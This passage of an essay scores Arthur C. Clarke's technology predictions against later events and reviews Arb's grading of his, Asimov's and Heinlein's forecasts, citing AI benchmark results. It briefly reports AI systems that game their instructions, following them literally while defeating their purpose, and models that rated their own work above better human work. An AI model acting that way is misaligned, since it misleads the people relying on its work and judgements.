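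That kind of translation took decades longer. The search engine AltaVista put Systran on the web for free in 1997, but it was good mainly for getting the gist of a text. The strong reading was met in 2016, when Google began moving its free service to neural networks. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu and colleagues, 2016) reported about 60 per cent fewer errors than the previous system made. Anyone who wants a translation fit for a contract or a poem would choose a later year, so on this reading Clarke's date was probably at least 46 years too early.

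### Artificial intelligence

On the weak reading, Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997 fulfilled the prediction three years early. Few people in 2000 thought so. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) covers a one-day conference held that October at Carnegie Mellon University. The article accepted that computers could win at chess, but judged that HAL's coherent answers to all sorts of questions were still beyond computer science. It joked that a student could probably still earn a doctorate for a robot that loaded a dishwasher without breaking the crystal.

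The speakers were more hopeful, though some had been wrong before. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. At the conference he called robot football the high point of current AI. Raj Reddy, who founded the university's robotics institute, doubted that society would spend billions on robots that exceed people. Clarke appeared on tape from Sri Lanka, when the chart's year for artificial intelligence was nearly over. The magazine quotes him on virtual reality, which he feared would be so pleasant that people would stop bothering with real life.

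Clarke's own book suggests a test for the strong reading. In "The Obsolescence of Man" he discusses the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal that a machine can think if someone exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Arb, a research consultancy that has graded many of Clarke's predictions, reproduces the passage in which he put such a machine decades away "but not centuries". In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), volunteers chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at once. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had been told to play a particular character.

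Five minutes is a short test, and HAL also ran a spaceship. But ChatGPT made fluent conversation on almost any subject commonplace from late 2022. The error in the chart's date could reasonably be put anywhere between 22 and 26 years. "Decades but not centuries" was a better forecast than that date.

### Global library and world brain

In 2011, the Guardian's reviewer saw a "tentative start" on the global library. That seems grudging, since Google had offered more than a million out-of-copyright books as free downloads in 2009. By 2019 it had scanned over 40 million books, compared with the 130 million or so it estimated in 2010 to exist. The library also has a potential audience of about six billion people, the number online in 2025 according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

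But people cannot read most of those scanned books in full, because they are still in copyright. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, lent out scans of printed books but withdrew about half a million titles after publishers sued. The 1962 promise, "Every library book on your home screen", is unmet for legal and commercial reasons, although engineers solved the technical part of the problem at roughly the date given in the copies of the chart.

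Clarke seems to have meant different things by the global library and the world brain, though Tinerj thought the internet might be both. The phrase "world brain" comes from H. G. Wells, who used it in the 1930s for a permanent encyclopaedia open to everyone. According to Wikipedia's article on Wells's book, Clarke expected the library first, and then a superintelligent computer that would contain the library and that people would consult about the world's problems. He suggested housing the computer in the old war rooms of the United States and the Soviet Union.

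Even with that gloss, the entry is almost too vague to score. If it requires only a machine that has read much of the library and answers questions from all over the world, the chatbots of the 2020s qualify about seventy-five years early. Nobody has yet built a single machine that governments share and trust, so if the entry requires one, the prediction stays open until 2100.

### Robots

General Motors put an industrial robot to work in 1961, a year before the book came out, so the weak reading would make Clarke's entry a prediction of something that already existed. He must have meant something more capable than a mechanical arm. Factories were using about 4.7 million robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of them repeat set movements in places that engineers have arranged around them.

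The driverless taxi is a better case for 2020. In October 2020, Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. If a car that finds its own way through traffic counts as a robot, tinerj's date is exactly right, although it is also the date most likely to be a copying mistake.

Housework has proved harder to automate. At the 2000 conference, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec said he expected home robots by 2010. People had robot vacuum cleaners by then, but they still do not have a machine that can routinely cook, tidy and load the dishwasher in any house.

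### Machine intelligence exceeding man's

A fair test of the weak reading is whether a machine has done creative intellectual work that the best people had tried and failed to do. In "The Obsolescence of Man", Clarke was arguing against people who said that no machine could show originality or creative power. Counting victory over the best human chess players would put the date in 1997, but Clarke himself called chess programs trifles.

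On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

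Alpöge helped by guiding the approach, until, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This looks much like the partnership of people and machines that Clarke expected to be brief. But mathematicians had guided one another towards this proof for 167 years without reaching it, so the machine was the new element.

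A second piece of evidence, a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, is weaker than it sounds. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported at launch that people could solve every game and that the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100 per cent, according to results that Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It did this in a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3 per cent in the standard one. The improvement was remarkably fast, but people can solve all these games too, so even a perfect score only shows a machine drawing level with them.

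METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) put that length at up to 27 hours for public models on its new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It found that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028, after a little over six more doublings. The trend could stop without warning, but it would have to slow down enormously for 2080 to be a reasonable estimate.

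Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, averaged 82 per cent. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

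These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A computer can check a proof in Lean or a finished puzzle, and METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's tasks required judgement about what was worth finding and whether the result was good. METR also sees progress on tasks that are hard to score, so the difference may not last. For now, machines surpass most people, and sometimes everyone, on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but fall short of a competent employee in some ordinary office work.

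Clarke did not foresee that machines' abilities would be so uneven. He compared the number of switches in a machine with the number in a brain, as though intelligence were a single quantity in which machines would eventually overtake people. No model meets his strong test, the ultra-intelligent machine.

Two founders of Google DeepMind think that even human-level machine intelligence is still to come. Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). He has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would be harder in one respect than proving the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann had already stated. Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI",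 a lower bar, a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026).

Both men work for a company that sells AI, and their forecasts are not independent of each other. But even if they are twenty years too optimistic, machines would match people three decades before 2080. The chart's date would then be right only if progress stopped near the human level for a generation, and Clarke had argued in 1968 that it would not. On the strong reading, the prediction is not yet due and can't be called wrong, but its date already looks decades too late.

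### Arb's grades for Clarke

The largest attempt to score Clarke's predictions covers all his non-fiction. Karnofsky describes its origins in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history. Critics replied that people are bad at long-range prediction, so in 2022 he had Arb examine the predictions of the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were chosen because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions.

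Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and spent about eight weeks extracting predictions by pattern-matching and by hand. Hired graders marked each prediction 0 for clearly wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for clearly right. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculation in line with a trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Arb offered readers five dollars for every cell they got corrected.

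The table gives the totals for predictions at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages exclude the ambiguous items, which the last column counts as wrong.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ambiguous items left out | Right, ambiguous items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

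Clarke did slightly better on purely technical predictions, with 51 per cent right. He did better still on those rated difficult, with 58 per cent, although there were only 28 of them and four were ambiguous. It would be odd if he were better at hard predictions, so the difficulty ratings may reflect the graders' judgement more than his ability. Karnofsky called his record "pretty solid overall" but found his correct predictions less impressive than Asimov's, partly because many amounted to saying that progress would be unexciting.

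No entry from the chart has turned up among the graded items, but Arb did grade some of the prose behind the entries. Clarke got full marks for predicting that people would call up documents from central libraries (difficulty 2) and that they would grow thinking machines rather than construct them (difficulty 3). Arb marked him wrong for arguing that intelligent machines would not be malevolent, citing a DeepMind collection of AI systems that followed their instructions literally but defeated the purpose. Those failures are not evidence of malice, which is what Clarke had denied.

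The engineer Dan Luu, who has graded other futurists much more harshly, objected that Karnofsky should have counted near misses as misses instead of dropping them. He also would not have graded some of the items marked clearly right, including a series of questions about computers in sport and a statement that something "may well" happen. He accepted that the three writers would still beat the futurists he had graded, the best of whom scored 10 per cent. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that strict marking hides an important difference, because a forecast of an unlikely event that happens a year late is much better than a forecast of one that never happens.

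The Clarke data has worse problems. Arb took its text of *Profiles of the Future* from a 2013 e-book but dated the predictions 1960, so Clarke could get credit for foresight in sentences he had revised decades later. Where he gave no date, Arb supplied one based on the average of his dated predictions. This gave many items from the book a target year of 1997, even though Clarke had disclaimed dates.

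A large share of the items, including all the AI forecasts for 2019, come from *July 20, 2019*, which Clarke mostly did not write, so his overall percentage partly reflects other people's forecasts. Arb meant to exclude fiction but graded an invented personal advertisement and an invented therapy session from that book.

Several of those AI grades have aged badly. Later events cannot change what was true in 2019, but they can show that a forecast was a few years early and not simply foolish:

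- Arb marked as wrong the forecast that computers would program computers and force thousands of programmers to retrain. Arb would have to think again about the first half, since METR now finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding tasks. The retraining is less certain.
- It called a program that could improvise like the jazz musicians Charles Mingus or Thelonious Monk ambiguous, because the music was not of consumer quality. Consumer services now generate whole songs on request.
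- It also gave an ambiguous mark to software that could criticise a piece of writing. The item comes from a joke in which a word processor tells the author he has used a phrase before, and he answers, "Shut up, Hal". This one is probably Clarke's own, and any chatbot can now do it.
- It marked AI psychotherapists as wrong. That was doubtful even for 2019, because Woebot, a therapy chatbot, had been available since 2017.

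Gavin Leech, one of Arb's founders, noticed the same difficulty while grading. He often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name.

The hardest grade to revise is the one for the prediction that AI would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities" in 2019. Arb's grader called it "Not right but not totally wrong". In 2019 the best language models could write a few plausible paragraphs before becoming incoherent, and three years later ChatGPT was answering questions from the public. Someone grading the prediction today would probably still give it a 1, but would consider it a near miss.
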